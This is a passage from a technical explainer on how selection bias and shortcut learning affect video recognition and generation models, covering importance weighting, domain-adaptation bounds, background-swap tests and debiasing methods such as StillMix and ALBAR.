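A test set held out from the same dataset has the same mix, so the test error is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75%. In use, where half the clips are outdoor, the error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%. The model's error rate on each kind of clip is the same in both cases, so the change in proportions alone more than triples the overall error. In a real system, the shortage of outdoor clips in the training data would probably also be one reason for the 40% error rate on them.

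### Correcting the proportions with weights

Importance weighting counts each clip in proportion to how under-represented its kind is. The weight is

w(x) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x)

which equals the share of that kind of clip in use divided by its share in the dataset. In the example, this gives 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.526 for indoor clips and 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 for outdoor clips. The weighted test error is then 0.95 × 0.526 × 5% + 0.05 × 10 × 40%, or 22.5%, the error that users will meet. A developer can use the same weights in training, so that a mistake on an outdoor clip costs 19 times as much as one on an indoor clip.

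The idea comes from survey statistics, where Horvitz and Thompson proved in 1952 that dividing each sampled value by its known selection probability gives an unbiased estimate of a mean (described in Rodemann and Bailie, 2025, *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data*). Cortes and colleagues show that, in machine learning, the expected weighted error likewise equals the error on the target population if the weights are exact and no input is excluded altogether.

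The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few clips now account for much of the total weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 10,000 clips in the example, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 52,600, so the effective sample size is about 1,900. The weighted estimate is therefore roughly as precise as an unweighted estimate from 1,900 clips sampled without bias.

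The loss grows quickly as selection becomes more uneven. If outdoor clips made up 0.5% of the dataset instead of 5%, each would have a weight of 100 and the effective sample size would be about 200. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that the errors from weighting can become too large when selection is this uneven. Weighting cannot correct for a group with no clips in the dataset, because the weight would be infinite and there would be no clips to apply it to.

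The same problem can occur within a group. If all the outdoor clips were filmed in sunshine, giving them a weight of 10 would make them count ten times as much but add no information about rain. Resampling, which some researchers use to make action datasets less dependent on scenery, has the same limit because it too only changes how much existing clips count.

Using weights also requires knowing them. Cortes and colleagues estimate them from a large unlabelled sample of the target population. For each kind of input, they count how many examples the sample contains and how many of those entered the training set. Video developers rarely have such a sample. They also can't count repeats of individual clips, since almost every clip is unique. They have to group clips by some summary of their content and assume that every clip in a group was equally likely to be selected. Clémençon and colleagues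 similarly use a compressed description of each image, because full images from different collections overlap too little for their method to work.

Selection by outcome is harder to correct. The formula still works in principle, and weights of 0.232 for successful stunts and 5.8 for failed ones would restore the true success rate of 20%. But calculating those weights requires the upload rates for successes and failures. An unlabelled sample of run-ups wouldn't provide those rates, because it wouldn't show how the attempts ended.

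Even correct importance weights may have little effect on a neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The importance weights mattered early in training, but their effect had largely vanished after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different importance weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, slightly more than the 78% for networks trained with the same importance weights but different random starting points.

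A network large enough to classify every training example correctly doesn't have to accept mistakes on one group to avoid them on another, so weighting some mistakes more heavily makes little difference. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large network parameters restored some of the weighting's effect, but developers then have to tune an unrelated setting to get the weighting they wanted. Their experiments weighted classes of still images and sentence pairs, not kinds of video. A video network that fits all its training clips should behave similarly, but one that makes a single pass through a huge collection may not fit them all.

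### A limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on the target error that doesn't require inclusion probabilities. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers,

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the model's error on the distribution that supplied the training data. The divergence d measures how much the source and target distributions differ, based on disagreements between models in the chosen class. Any two models disagree on some fraction of source videos and some fraction of target videos, and d is twice the largest difference between those fractions across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined source and target error that any single model in the class can achieve.

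In the indoor-outdoor example, two models might agree on every indoor clip and disagree on every outdoor one. They would disagree on 5% of the dataset and 50% of the clips in use, so half of d is 45 percentage points. The upper bound on the target error is then 6.75% + 45% + λ, or at least 51.75%. The actual error is 22.5%, and random guessing on a yes-or-no question has an error of 50%, so the bound is correct but doesn't help anyone decide whether to use the model.

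In practice, two of the three terms are also hard to obtain. A developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled videos by training a classifier to distinguish source from target, much as Torralba and Efros trained one to identify which dataset a sample came from. If the classifier correctly places 90% of the videos from each side, half of the divergence is at least 80 percentage points. Large networks often separate collections this well, sometimes using details irrelevant to the task, such as resolution.

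Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term, which grows with the flexibility of the model class, as measured by its VC dimension (the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way). With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled clips from each side, this term is about 21, far above 1, the highest possible error rate.

Measuring λ would require correct answers for target videos, and a developer who had those could test the model directly without needing the bound. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both distributions, and training on source videos alone can't be expected to succeed.

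λ is still needed under covariate shift, even though each video then has the same correct answer everywhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with counterexamples. In the first, evenly spaced points on a line alternate between the training distribution, where the answer is always "no", and the target distribution, where it is always "yes". No point has two answers, so covariate shift holds, and the divergence is tiny because the two sets are closely interleaved. But the best model for the training points answers "no" everywhere, so it is wrong about every target point.

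Real videos are unlikely to alternate like this, but a rule about identical inputs still guarantees very little, because the clips a model processes in use are almost never identical to its training clips. Learning also depends on similar videos having similar answers and on the model judging similarity correctly. The same paper proves that importance weighting can fail for a related reason. Some pairs of tasks look the same in the training data, but weighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

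### When unequal selection does no lasting harm

Under some conditions, covariate shift only slows learning. Suppose a program predicts the path of a thrown ball from its first few frames and has to learn the strength of gravity from videos of low throws. If it uses the correct equation of motion, it will also predict high throws correctly. If it fits a straight line instead, the best line depends on which throws are in the dataset. Statisticians call the first model well-specified, because its class contains the true relation, and the second misspecified. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), Shimodaira showed in 2000 that weighting matters for misspecified models, while well-specified ones reach the best solution without it.

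Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a stronger result. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed answers most probable, is then as good as any possible method in the worst case, up to a constant factor. It uses only the source data, without weights. Beyond a certain sample size n, the excess error on the target is at most proportional to

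Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

apart from a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target data, which measure how precisely each kind of data determines the parameters. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The result is large when the training videos say little about a parameter that matters in use.

In a simple version of the indoor-outdoor example, the model estimates only two numbers, one from indoor clips and one from outdoor clips. The trace is then 0.526 + 10, or about 10.5, compared with 2 if the dataset had the same mix as the clips in use. The developer therefore needs about 5.3 times as many clips for the same accuracy, the same ratio as 10,000 to 1,900. The excess error still goes to zero as the number of clips grows.

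Ge and colleagues argue that this case is increasingly relevant because large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified. That is plausible, but their theorem also requires one set of parameters to fit the data best, and flexibility makes this harder to satisfy. If every soccer clip in a dataset shows a soccer field, a large network can fit the data by recognising either the movement or the grass. Both solutions fit the data equally well, and their predictions differ only on kinds of clips missing from the dataset.

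Most video models also receive only a limited number of frames at reduced resolution, which may hide the movement that identifies the action. The best prediction then relies partly on the scenery, and how well scenery predicts the action depends on how the clips were selected. A dataset can therefore satisfy the covariate shift assumption for the full videos but violate it for the frames the model receives. If selection depends on the outcome, as with the stunts, the theorem doesn't apply at all.

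Ge and colleagues find that plain maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice for misspecified models, and that a weighted version is optimal in some worst cases if the weights have an upper limit. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* notes a lack of systematic work on models that are both misspecified and very large. Many video models are probably both.

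### When only some causes of selection are known

Collectors usually know only some of the reasons why videos were included, and weighting by those reasons may leave most of the error in place. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measures an example in language models. It examines a score for how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects the way it reaches an answer, which becomes biased when only correctly solved problems are scored. The bias could be measured because the true score over all problems was available. Weighting by the number of testable reasoning steps removed 23% of the bias, and a more flexible version of the weighting removed 34%.

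A developer can instead calculate how bad the error could be. In the invented example, suppose the developer knows that half of the use is outdoors but not how often it rains there. The model is wrong on 5% of indoor clips, 30% of sunny outdoor clips and 80% of rainy ones. If it never rains, the overall error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. If it always rains, the error is 42.5%, and a cautious developer would plan for that figure.

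*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) generalizes this reasoning. Its method requires full data on some causes of selection in the target population, but only the averages and variances of the other candidate causes. It uses those summaries to identify the remaining causes, then weights each training example by the known causes and, for the others, assumes whichever value would make that example most common. Because it makes this worst-case assumption separately for each example, the resulting limit is at least as cautious as the one from the rain calculation.

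They tested the method on health records from 255,612 people in the American research programme All of Us, creating the selection bias artificially so that they knew the true error. The calculated limit was reasonably tight and held in 97% of the tests, compared with 82% for the best of the simpler weighting methods. They also tested the method on real selection bias by training models on patients from one Boston hospital and using All of Us as the target population. The estimates were close to the true errors for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the only two conditions they could check.

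Economists and statisticians have another approach for causes that nobody recorded. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) gives a limit on the bias in an estimated treatment effect. The limit depends on how strongly the unrecorded cause predicts the outcome and how strongly it predicts selection, and the researcher has to judge both. For the stunt videos, the researcher would judge how strongly something like a skater's embarrassment is related to falling and to not uploading.

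None of these tests involved video. Liu and colleagues concentrated on records with a few categories, such as age group and type of insurance, for which national statistics exist. No comparable statistics describe how much of the world's video shows rain or a dimly lit kitchen. Their method also assumes that every kind of case in the target population had some chance of selection, so it gives no limit for videos that could never have entered the dataset.

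## How recognition models learn the scene instead of the action

When every soccer clip in the training data shows a soccer field, a network often learns to recognise the grass instead of the players' movement. Researchers call a cue like this a *shortcut*, because it predicts the answer in the collected data but not in general. Most known shortcuts in video are *static cues*, meaning information visible in a single frame, such as scenery, objects or clothing.

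### Why training favours the scene

Suppose two models are trained to tell two actions apart. One uses only the scene and is right on 95% of the collected clips, because the scene matches the action in that share of them. The other uses only the movement and is right on 85%, because the people are sometimes small, blurred or partly hidden. A held-out test from the same collection gives the same figures, so a developer who compares the models will choose the scene-based one. If the scene matches the action in only half of the clips the models are later used on, the scene-based model's accuracy drops to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the movement-based model's accuracy stays at 85%.

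A network that receives both cues has the same problem. If the two cues fail independently, they disagree in 18.5% of the collected clips, and the scene is right in 77% of those disagreements. The network therefore makes the fewest mistakes by always following the scene, which gives it the same 95% accuracy as if it ignored the movement. Movement still affects how confident the network should be (99% when the cues agree, 77% when they don't), so training gives movement some weight, but not enough to change the answer. In the new setting, the movement is right in 85% of the disagreements, but the network still follows the scene.

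Many video networks can also detect static cues before they train on any video, because they begin with weights learned from photographs. I3D, a widely used one, starts with the filters of an image network copied across time. *REPAIR* (Li and Vasconcelos, 2019) points out that such a network should initially produce the same output for a clip played forwards or backwards. It can already recognise grass, but it has to learn from the video data that order matters.

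Li and Vasconcelos demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits, where they could control the shortcut exactly. They gave each digit a typical colour, varied how much the colours of different digits overlapped, and trained a small network on them. When colour alone was almost enough to identify the digit, the network did very well on new coloured digits but scored close to 10%, which is chance level, on the original grey ones. Training on more digits coloured in the same way would not have helped.

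### Measuring representation bias

*Representation bias* is the degree to which one kind of information alone, such as objects or single frames, is enough to solve a dataset. Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, defined it as

B(D, φ) = log( M(D, φ) / M_rnd )

Here D is the dataset and φ is the kind of information. M(D, φ) is the best accuracy any classifier can reach on the dataset using only that information, and M_rnd is the accuracy of guessing. A bias of zero means the information is useless for the task.

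It's impossible to test every classifier, so the researchers tested one for each of three kinds of information, which were objects, scenes and the attributes of people. For each kind, they used an image network trained to recognise it to summarise the frames of a video. A simple classifier then predicted the action from each frame's summary, and they averaged its predictions over 25 frames. Averaging ignores the order of the frames, so this method can't use movement directly.

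Of the eight datasets measured, Kinetics was the largest and had the highest object bias, at 4.51. UCF101, which has about 13,000 web clips of 101 actions, came next at 4.33. All eight were more biased towards objects than towards people or scenes. If the scores use the natural logarithm, UCF101's score means that object features alone identified the action in about 76% of the test clips.

The formula makes datasets with few classes look better than they are, since the bias can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. KTH, an early dataset with six actions, has an object bias of 1.47. That is almost the same as the 1.48 of Diving48, a dataset of 48 kinds of dive. But working backwards from the formula, object features identify about 74% of the clips in KTH and only 9% of those in Diving48. REPAIR introduced a version without this fault:

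B = 1 − R / H

H is the uncertainty about the label without the video, and R is the average uncertainty that remains when a classifier is given only the chosen kind of information. The result ranges from 0, where that information doesn't reduce the uncertainty, to 1, where it fully determines the label.

The RESOUND paper introduced Diving48 to test whether models can follow longer movements when static cues don't help. The dataset contains 18,404 clips from major diving competitions, and its classes differ in the take-off, the number of somersaults and twists, and the body position in flight. Nearly every clip shows a board, a pool and spectators, so the surroundings reveal little about which dive is being performed. The network C3D scored 11.5% with 8 frames of each dive and 27.6% with 64, compared with about 2% for guessing.

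A dataset can have low representation bias and still have high selection bias. Diving48 covers a tiny and unusual part of the video that a general recogniser is meant to handle, and has no clips of people falling into water by accident, for example. Conversely, a random sample of the world's video would still have considerable representation bias, because people mostly play soccer on soccer fields. Selection bias adds to the problem when the collection method links actions to scenes more strongly than they are linked in the video the model is used on. This probably happened with Kinetics, whose clips were found by searching for typical-looking examples.

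### Solving datasets from lists of objects

*Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) measured representation bias by converting videos to text. A vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6, described each of eight evenly spaced frames from every video. A language model then extracted the visible objects, the activities, or only the verbs from these descriptions. A classifier that works from the object lists can't use movement, because the lists don't mention it.

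They used two kinds of classifier. The first compares a list with the class names and receives no training on the dataset. It can infer that a video containing a piano probably shows "playing piano", which they call common-sense bias. The second trains on the lists from the dataset's training videos, so it can also learn accidental associations, which they call dataset bias. For example, mirrors and bunches of flowers often appear in videos labelled "apply makeup".

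Six of the study's twelve datasets are for recognising actions. For these, the table shows the accuracy of both classifiers when they received only lists of objects. The last column gives the share of test videos that the team marked as solvable from objects alone.

| Dataset | No training on the dataset | Trained on the dataset | Marked as solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 63.3% | 80.3% | 73% |
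| Kinetics-400 | 45.9% | 60.7% | 55% |
| Kinetics-600 | 41.8% | 60.4% | 55% |
| Kinetics-700 | 37.0% | 52.3% | 48% |
| Moments in Time | 21.0% | 27.8% | 24% |
| Something-Something V2 | 5.3% | 13.6% | 7% |

The figures for Something-Something are low because Goyal and colleagues had workers perform each action on objects they chose themselves. Even on this dataset, a classifier trained on object lists does far better than guessing among 174 classes. The difference between the first two columns is the better guide to collection habits, because class names alone don't reveal them. But some of that difference is harmless, since training also teaches a classifier facts, such as which equipment a sport uses.

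The other six datasets (MSR-VTT, DiDeMo, ActivityNet, LSMDC, YouCook2 and Spoken Moments in Time) test whether a model can find the video that matches a caption. On DiDeMo, the right video ranked first in 27.0% of cases with object lists and 27.2% with full descriptions. The gap was much larger on Spoken Moments in Time (29.8% and 45.9%), where objects alone were not enough.

Verbs alone did much worse than objects on Kinetics-400, with 24.8% against 45.9% for the untrained classifier. This is weak evidence about movement because the verbs came from descriptions of still frames, which often can't show whether somebody is opening or closing a door. Many class names also include an object.

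Shvetsova and colleagues also report that, on every dataset except ActivityNet, the best single frame did about as well as all eight. But they chose that frame by its score, which requires knowing the correct answer and inflates the result. The middle frame, a fairer comparison, scored 39.7% on Kinetics-400, compared with 48.0% for all eight frames in order, so a single frame was enough to reach most of the eight-frame score.

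The method depends on accurate descriptions. Seven people checked 761 objects that the software had listed for 100 UCF101 frames and confirmed 87.6% of them. After a closer look, the team judged that 45 of the objects, or 6%, were not in the frames.

They then removed the test videos marked as solvable and tested 30 video models on the full and reduced test sets. Every model tested on Kinetics-400 lost accuracy on the reduced set, with one falling from 85.0% to 71.9% and another from 61.4% to 36.9%. On Something-Something, the losses were only about two or three points. Some models also changed rank, so the full test sets had partly rewarded object recognition.

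Shvetsova and colleagues interpret a large drop as a sign that a model relies on objects. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it overstates how much any one model relies on them. A video in which software can easily list the relevant objects is probably also clear and well framed, so removing it makes the test harder even for a model that uses only movement. Removing the same number of videos while keeping the original mix of actions reduced the first model's drop from 13.1 points to 9.5. The reduced test sets also contain only videos from the original collections, so they don't test how a model handles scenes missing from those collections.

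### Swapping the background and freezing the person

A more direct test makes the cues conflict. In *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2023), Li, Liu and colleagues made two sets of altered videos from the test clips of Kinetics-400, UCF101 and HMDB51, a smaller collection taken largely from films. For the first, SCUBA, they cut out the people and pasted them onto unrelated backgrounds, which were photographs of places, computer-generated paintings or wavy stripes. This preserved the original movement. For the second, SCUFO, they repeated a single frame from each SCUBA video, which removed the movement as well. A model that correctly labels the action in a SCUFO clip must be using the person's appearance, pose or equipment.

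The table shows the accuracy of Video Swin-T, a small video transformer, after ordinary training.

| Test clips from | Unaltered | New background (SCUBA) | New background, no movement (SCUFO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% |
| UCF101 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 5.8% |
| HMDB51 | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% |

Changing the background lowered Swin-T's accuracy by between 30 and 54 points. TSM, a network of a different design, lost even more. On Kinetics, Swin-T still named the action in 18% of the frozen clips, compared with the 0.25% expected from guessing among 400 actions. When Li, Liu and colleagues inserted a motionless person from another video into HMDB51 clips with striped backgrounds, Swin-T's accuracy fell by another five points.

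Cutting and pasting can also damage the video, so crowd workers checked whether the moving parts of the SCUBA clips showed the labelled action. The majority vote was yes for 96% of the UCF101 clips, 86% of the HMDB51 clips and 85% of the Kinetics clips, so the action is still visible in most of them. But confirming a suggested action is easier than choosing one from 400, so these percentages can't be directly compared with the model's accuracy. The unnatural look of a person on a striped background probably also causes some of the model's drop in accuracy.

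The UCF101 version was too easy. Fioresi and colleagues noticed that it cut people out with rectangular boxes, so a skier was pasted onto the new background with a patch of snow. They remade the clips with outlines that follow the body, and the same kind of network then scored 18.8% instead of 42.3%. The leftover scenery apparently accounted for much of the earlier accuracy, although a tighter outline may also remove useful equipment.

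Real videos of actions in unusual places avoid the problems of pasting. Duan and colleagues collected such clips from YouTube and also rearranged Kinetics. For 200 of its actions, they trained models on 80,000 clips with the more common scenes and tested them on about 10,000 with the rarest. An image-based network scored 76.2% on ordinary test clips, 53.7% on the rare-scene clips and 55.8% on the YouTube clips. Accuracy fell as they reduced the number of scene types that the training and test clips shared.

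### A fish, a laser and a camera operator

The way videos are collected can also create shortcuts unrelated to scenery. In *Automatic evaluation of herding behavior in towed fishing gear*, Guðfinnsson, Vilhjálmsson and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of network on underwater videos from an experimental trawl off Iceland. The trawl herded fish with laser beams instead of the usual front section, and the networks classified each clip as showing a fish reacting to the lasers, a fish not reacting, or no fish. The 624 clips, each about one second long, all came from two hauls that together lasted two hours.

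The networks' average accuracies were 63%, 54% and 60%, compared with about a third for guessing. The team then made heat maps of the parts of each frame that contributed most to a prediction, which mostly highlighted the laser lines and the pixels next to them. In one clip, a network correctly predicted a reaction with 75% confidence, but the map showed no activity around the clearly visible fish.

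The position of the laser lines in the frame depended on where the camera was pointing, and an operator on the ship could turn the camera at any time. If more fish reacted while the camera pointed in one direction, a network could do better than chance by learning the most common class for each direction, without detecting any fish. The team also split the clips randomly between training and testing. Clips from the same stretch of filming could therefore end up in both sets, and the shortcut would have worked in the test too.

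Guðfinnsson and colleagues raise this possibility as a question, and the heat maps alone can't settle it. A fish that reacts to a laser is likely to be near one, so some attention to the lines is appropriate. A heat map shows which area mattered but not why. Filming fish with the camera in new positions, or balancing the classes within each direction, would be a better test.

Two other shortcuts in the same data had nothing to do with fish and existed only because of how people had recorded and prepared the clips. The original frames showed the date and time in one corner, and networks trained on uncropped frames responded strongly to the digits for the day and the minute. The team therefore cropped out the time before the main experiments. In another trial, they added blank frames to short clips to make all the clips the same length. Accuracy seemed to improve, but they concluded that the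 network was using the number of blank frames to predict the class.

### Questions that need no video

Video-language models can also rely on the wording of a question. Researchers reported in 2026 that 40 to 60% of the questions in popular video benchmarks are answerable from the text alone. For example, "fries them" is a better guess than "paints them" for what a chef does after chopping onions. A model can therefore get a high score on such a benchmark without understanding the videos.

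The figure needs a comparison with chance. If it is the accuracy of a model that receives only the text, and each question has four possible answers, guessing would give 25%. An accuracy of 50% would then mean that the model can answer about a third of the questions from the text and guesses on the rest, getting a quarter of those right.

When a model can answer questions about a video from the text alone, that is mainly evidence about how people write questions. The model can't be using the scenery because it receives no video, and we can learn little from its score about which videos are missing from the benchmark or the training data. Rewriting the questions could fix the problem without adding any clips.

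Video selection can still contribute indirectly. "Fries them" is a good guess because most cooking videos follow a familiar sequence. The guess would fail more often on a benchmark that included more burnt, abandoned or unusual meals. To separate the two causes, a benchmark could pair each question with two videos that have different correct answers. A model that uses only the text would give the same answer for both videos, so it would be right on at most one.

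A model that uses the video can still take a shortcut by relying on the background. InternVL3, for example, named the action suggested by the background more often than the one the person was performing. Language may strengthen such shortcuts. When Shvetsova and colleagues tested models on matching captions to videos, larger models and those trained on more data relied more on objects, whereas the researchers found the opposite for action recognition. They suggest that a larger language component learns more object names and makes the visual component focus more on objects, but they did not test this explanation separately.

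### Changing the training clips

The simplest remedy is to use fewer of the clips whose action can be predicted from a single frame. REPAIR does this by giving each clip a weight between 0 and 1. It trains a simple classifier to predict the action from single-frame features and lowers the weights of the clips that are easy to classify. It alternates between these two steps, so the classifier continues to learn static cues from the clips that still have high weights. Unlike the importance weights described earlier, which match the proportions of the target population, these weights are meant to make static cues less useful.

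Li and Vasconcelos trained I3D on 12 Kinetics actions that also occur in HMDB51, then tested it on HMDB51 without further training. Its mean average precision rose from 61.5 with all the Kinetics clips to 63.5 with the best-weighted 75%. The gain was modest, but most of it remained when the model was trained on only a quarter of the clips (63.2). The models trained on the reduced sets also distinguished more strongly between videos played forwards and backwards. Five of the 12 actions did not show the expected link between lower bias and better transfer. Li and Vasconcelos did not test the method on videos with conflicting cues.

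Reweighting can't supply scenes that are missing, so Duan and colleagues looked for more examples on the web. Their method, OmniDebias, uses a trained recogniser to find web images or videos that show the required actions. It then sorts the examples of each action by how common their scene is and keeps the one-third of them with the rarest scenes.

They compared this third with other selections of the same kind of material, which separates the effect of variety from the effect of having more data. The table gives results for the image-based network, trained on the common-scene clips from Kinetics plus the stated selection of web images.

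| Added web images | Rare scenes in Kinetics | Unusual scenes on YouTube | Ordinary test clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.8% | 76.2% |
| Third with the commonest scenes | 53.9% | 60.0% | 76.0% |
| Random third | 57.5% | 64.1% | 77.2% |
| All | 58.4% | 65.5% | 77.8% |
| Third with the rarest scenes | 60.0% | 68.3% | 77.4% |

Adding hundreds of thousands of web images with common scenes to the training data barely improved accuracy on the rare scenes in Kinetics. Adding the same number with rare scenes raised it by 6.3 points, more than adding all the images did. The same scene classifier selected the web images and defined which Kinetics scenes were rare, so the YouTube clips are a more independent test. Accuracy on those clips rose by 12.5 points but remained about nine points lower than on ordinary clips.

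### Changing the training process

A developer can also keep the same clips and make the shortcut less useful during training, for example by pasting the moving people onto other backgrounds. FAME, which does this, raised Swin-T's accuracy on the SCUBA version of HMDB51 from 43.9% to 51.4%. But it also raised accuracy on the frozen clips from 20.5% to 26.9%. The model apparently came to rely less on scenery and more on people's appearance and equipment.

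Li, Liu and colleagues propose StillMix, which works on the whole frame. They first train a network to predict the action from single frames and collect the frames on which it is most confident. This finds misleading static cues without anyone having to name them. During the main training, they blend one of these frames into a video of any action as a motionless overlay and keep the video's original label. For example, a golf course may appear over a clip of somebody brushing their hair, which makes the golf course a less reliable clue to golf. The overlay has to be strong enough for the method to work. Training the extra network adds about 8% to the training time.

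ALBAR, from Fioresi and colleagues, applies a penalty instead. It makes a motionless copy of each training clip by repeating one frame, and gives both versions to the same network. Training rewards the correct answer for the moving clip and penalises it for the motionless one. With this penalty alone, the network can still learn which action goes with the frame and then output a different action with high confidence. A second term therefore pushes the network to give every action the same probability when nothing moves. A third term limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the motionless clip, which makes training more stable.

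The next table compares the methods on HMDB51, again with Swin-T. Contrasted accuracy is the share of clips in which the model classifies the action correctly when the person moves but not when the same person is frozen.

| Training | Unaltered | SCUBA (higher is better) | SCUFO (lower is better) | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 51.4% | 26.9% | 29.7% |
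| StillMix | 74.8% | 51.8% | 13.4% | 40.3% |
| ALBAR | 72.8% | 53.5% | 1.5% | 53.2% |
| ALBAR with StillMix | 74.3% | 54.2% | 1.4% | 53.7% |

The last column exaggerates ALBAR's lead, because ALBAR's training penalises correct answers on motionless clips and SCUFO consists of such clips. Because of the loophole, the model trained with only the first penalty scored 0% on SCUFO, the best possible result, even though Fioresi and colleagues found that it had still learned the static associations. Its SCUBA accuracy was 42.3%, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

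On SCUBA, the fairer comparison, ALBAR is less than two points ahead of StillMix. In the test with a motionless person from another video, ALBAR scores 48.1% and StillMix 47.4%, both well above the 36.6% for ordinary training. On the corrected UCF101 clips, SCUBA accuracy rose from 18.8% with ordinary training to 24.7% with StillMix, 26.3% with ALBAR and 31.2% with both. The model trained with both scores three times as high on unaltered clips.

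The gains are smaller on larger datasets. On Kinetics, StillMix raised Swin-T's SCUBA accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.1%, and its accuracy on Duan and colleagues' YouTube clips by 2.3 points. FAME reached 48.8% on the Kinetics version of SCUBA but gained almost nothing on the YouTube clips, so a method that works with pasted backgrounds may not work with real ones. The Kinetics results come from single training runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

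### When the context is real evidence

Scenery and objects are often good evidence of the action. A person moving their arms in a swimming pool is probably swimming, and a distant or blurred clip may contain no better clue. RESOUND says that there is nothing intrinsically wrong with such biases, and that a recogniser should use a person detector if it helps. In the invented example at the start of this section, the scene-based model is still the better choice if the scene matches the action in more than 85% of the clips it is used on. Stopping it from using the scene would then make it worse.

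ALBAR assumes that no static information should be useful, which Fioresi and colleagues list as a limitation. Taken literally, it means a model should not use a guitar as evidence of guitar playing. Still, on unaltered clips, ALBAR lost only 1.1 points on HMDB51 and 0.5 on UCF101. Duan and colleagues also tested a method that penalises a network for learning features that identify the scene or the objects. It gained 4.5 points on the YouTube clips and lost 0.7 on ordinary ones.

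These losses in accuracy were measured on test clips collected in the same way as the training clips, so the shortcut still works on them. Whether the losses are worth accepting depends on how often the context is misleading in use. On HMDB51, ALBAR loses 1.1 points on unaltered clips and gains 9.6 on SCUBA clips. If these figures held in use, ALBAR would be more accurate overall when clips like SCUBA's made up more than about 10% of the total. This is only a rough estimate, because real unusual scenes are not pasted backgrounds and the 1.1-point loss is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

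The harm a mistake does matters as well as its frequency. A few mislabelled frisbee players are acceptable in a video search engine if its other results improve. This trade is harder to accept in a fall detector, because a person lying on a sofa is usually resting, and the detector is meant to catch the rare case when they are not.

Some remedies don't require giving up accuracy on ordinary clips. StillMix did not clearly reduce accuracy on them, and OmniDebias improved accuracy on both ordinary and unusual scenes. The examples OmniDebias adds make each scene a less certain sign of any one action. A network trained on them can still treat a soccer field as evidence of soccer, but it benefits more from also using what the players are doing.

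## What video generators do when asked for something outside their training range

A video generator turns almost any prompt or opening frame into a video, just as a recogniser gives an unfamiliar clip one of its existing labels. The video can look smooth and sharp even when the motion is wrong. To test whether gaps in the training data cause such mistakes, researchers need to know what the generator trained on. They rarely know this for large generators, so the most precise experiments use small models and simulated videos.

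### How a diffusion model continues a clip

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from video. During training, the developer mixes a video V with random noise ε:

V_t = √γ_t × V + √(1 − γ_t) × ε

The factor γ_t falls from 1, where the video is clean, to 0, where only noise remains. A network receives the mixture V_t and estimates the noise in it. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error of this estimate. In practice, a separate network first compresses each video, and the developer adds the noise to the compressed version.

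To continue a clip, the network also receives the clip's opening frames without noise. It starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step until it has a clean video that continues from those frames. A number called the *seed* determines the starting noise, so different seeds give different continuations of the same frames.

Training rewards a video model for matching the videos in its dataset and does not give it the laws of motion. The model could therefore learn the rule that a rolling ball keeps its speed, or learn only how balls move at the speeds in the dataset.

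### Speeds and sizes outside the range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested which of these a diffusion model learns. They simulated three kinds of event in a two-dimensional world ten units wide: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling along a curve. In the training videos, the balls had radii between 0.7 and 1.5 units and speeds between 1 and 4 units per second, so the team knew exactly which subclass of events the training data covered.

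The researchers trained diffusion networks of three sizes, from 22 to 310 million parameters, on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos of each event. They trained every network from scratch, so no earlier data could affect the results. Each network received the first three frames of a 32-frame video, which are enough to work out the ball's speed, and generated the rest.

Some test videos combined sizes and speeds within the training range in new ways. Others had balls smaller or larger than those in training, speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, or both. Software located the ball in each generated frame, calculated its speed and averaged the difference from the true speed. The same procedure gave an error of 0.010 on the true videos, which is about the lowest a model could achieve.

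For constant-speed motion, the 310-million-parameter network trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012 inside the training range and 0.427 outside it. More data and more parameters consistently reduced the error inside the range but had no reliable effect outside it. The middle-sized network's errors outside the range were 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the number of videos rose from 30,000 to 3 million. A 456-million-parameter network, trained only on constant-speed motion, did no better. Collisions and falling balls showed the same pattern.

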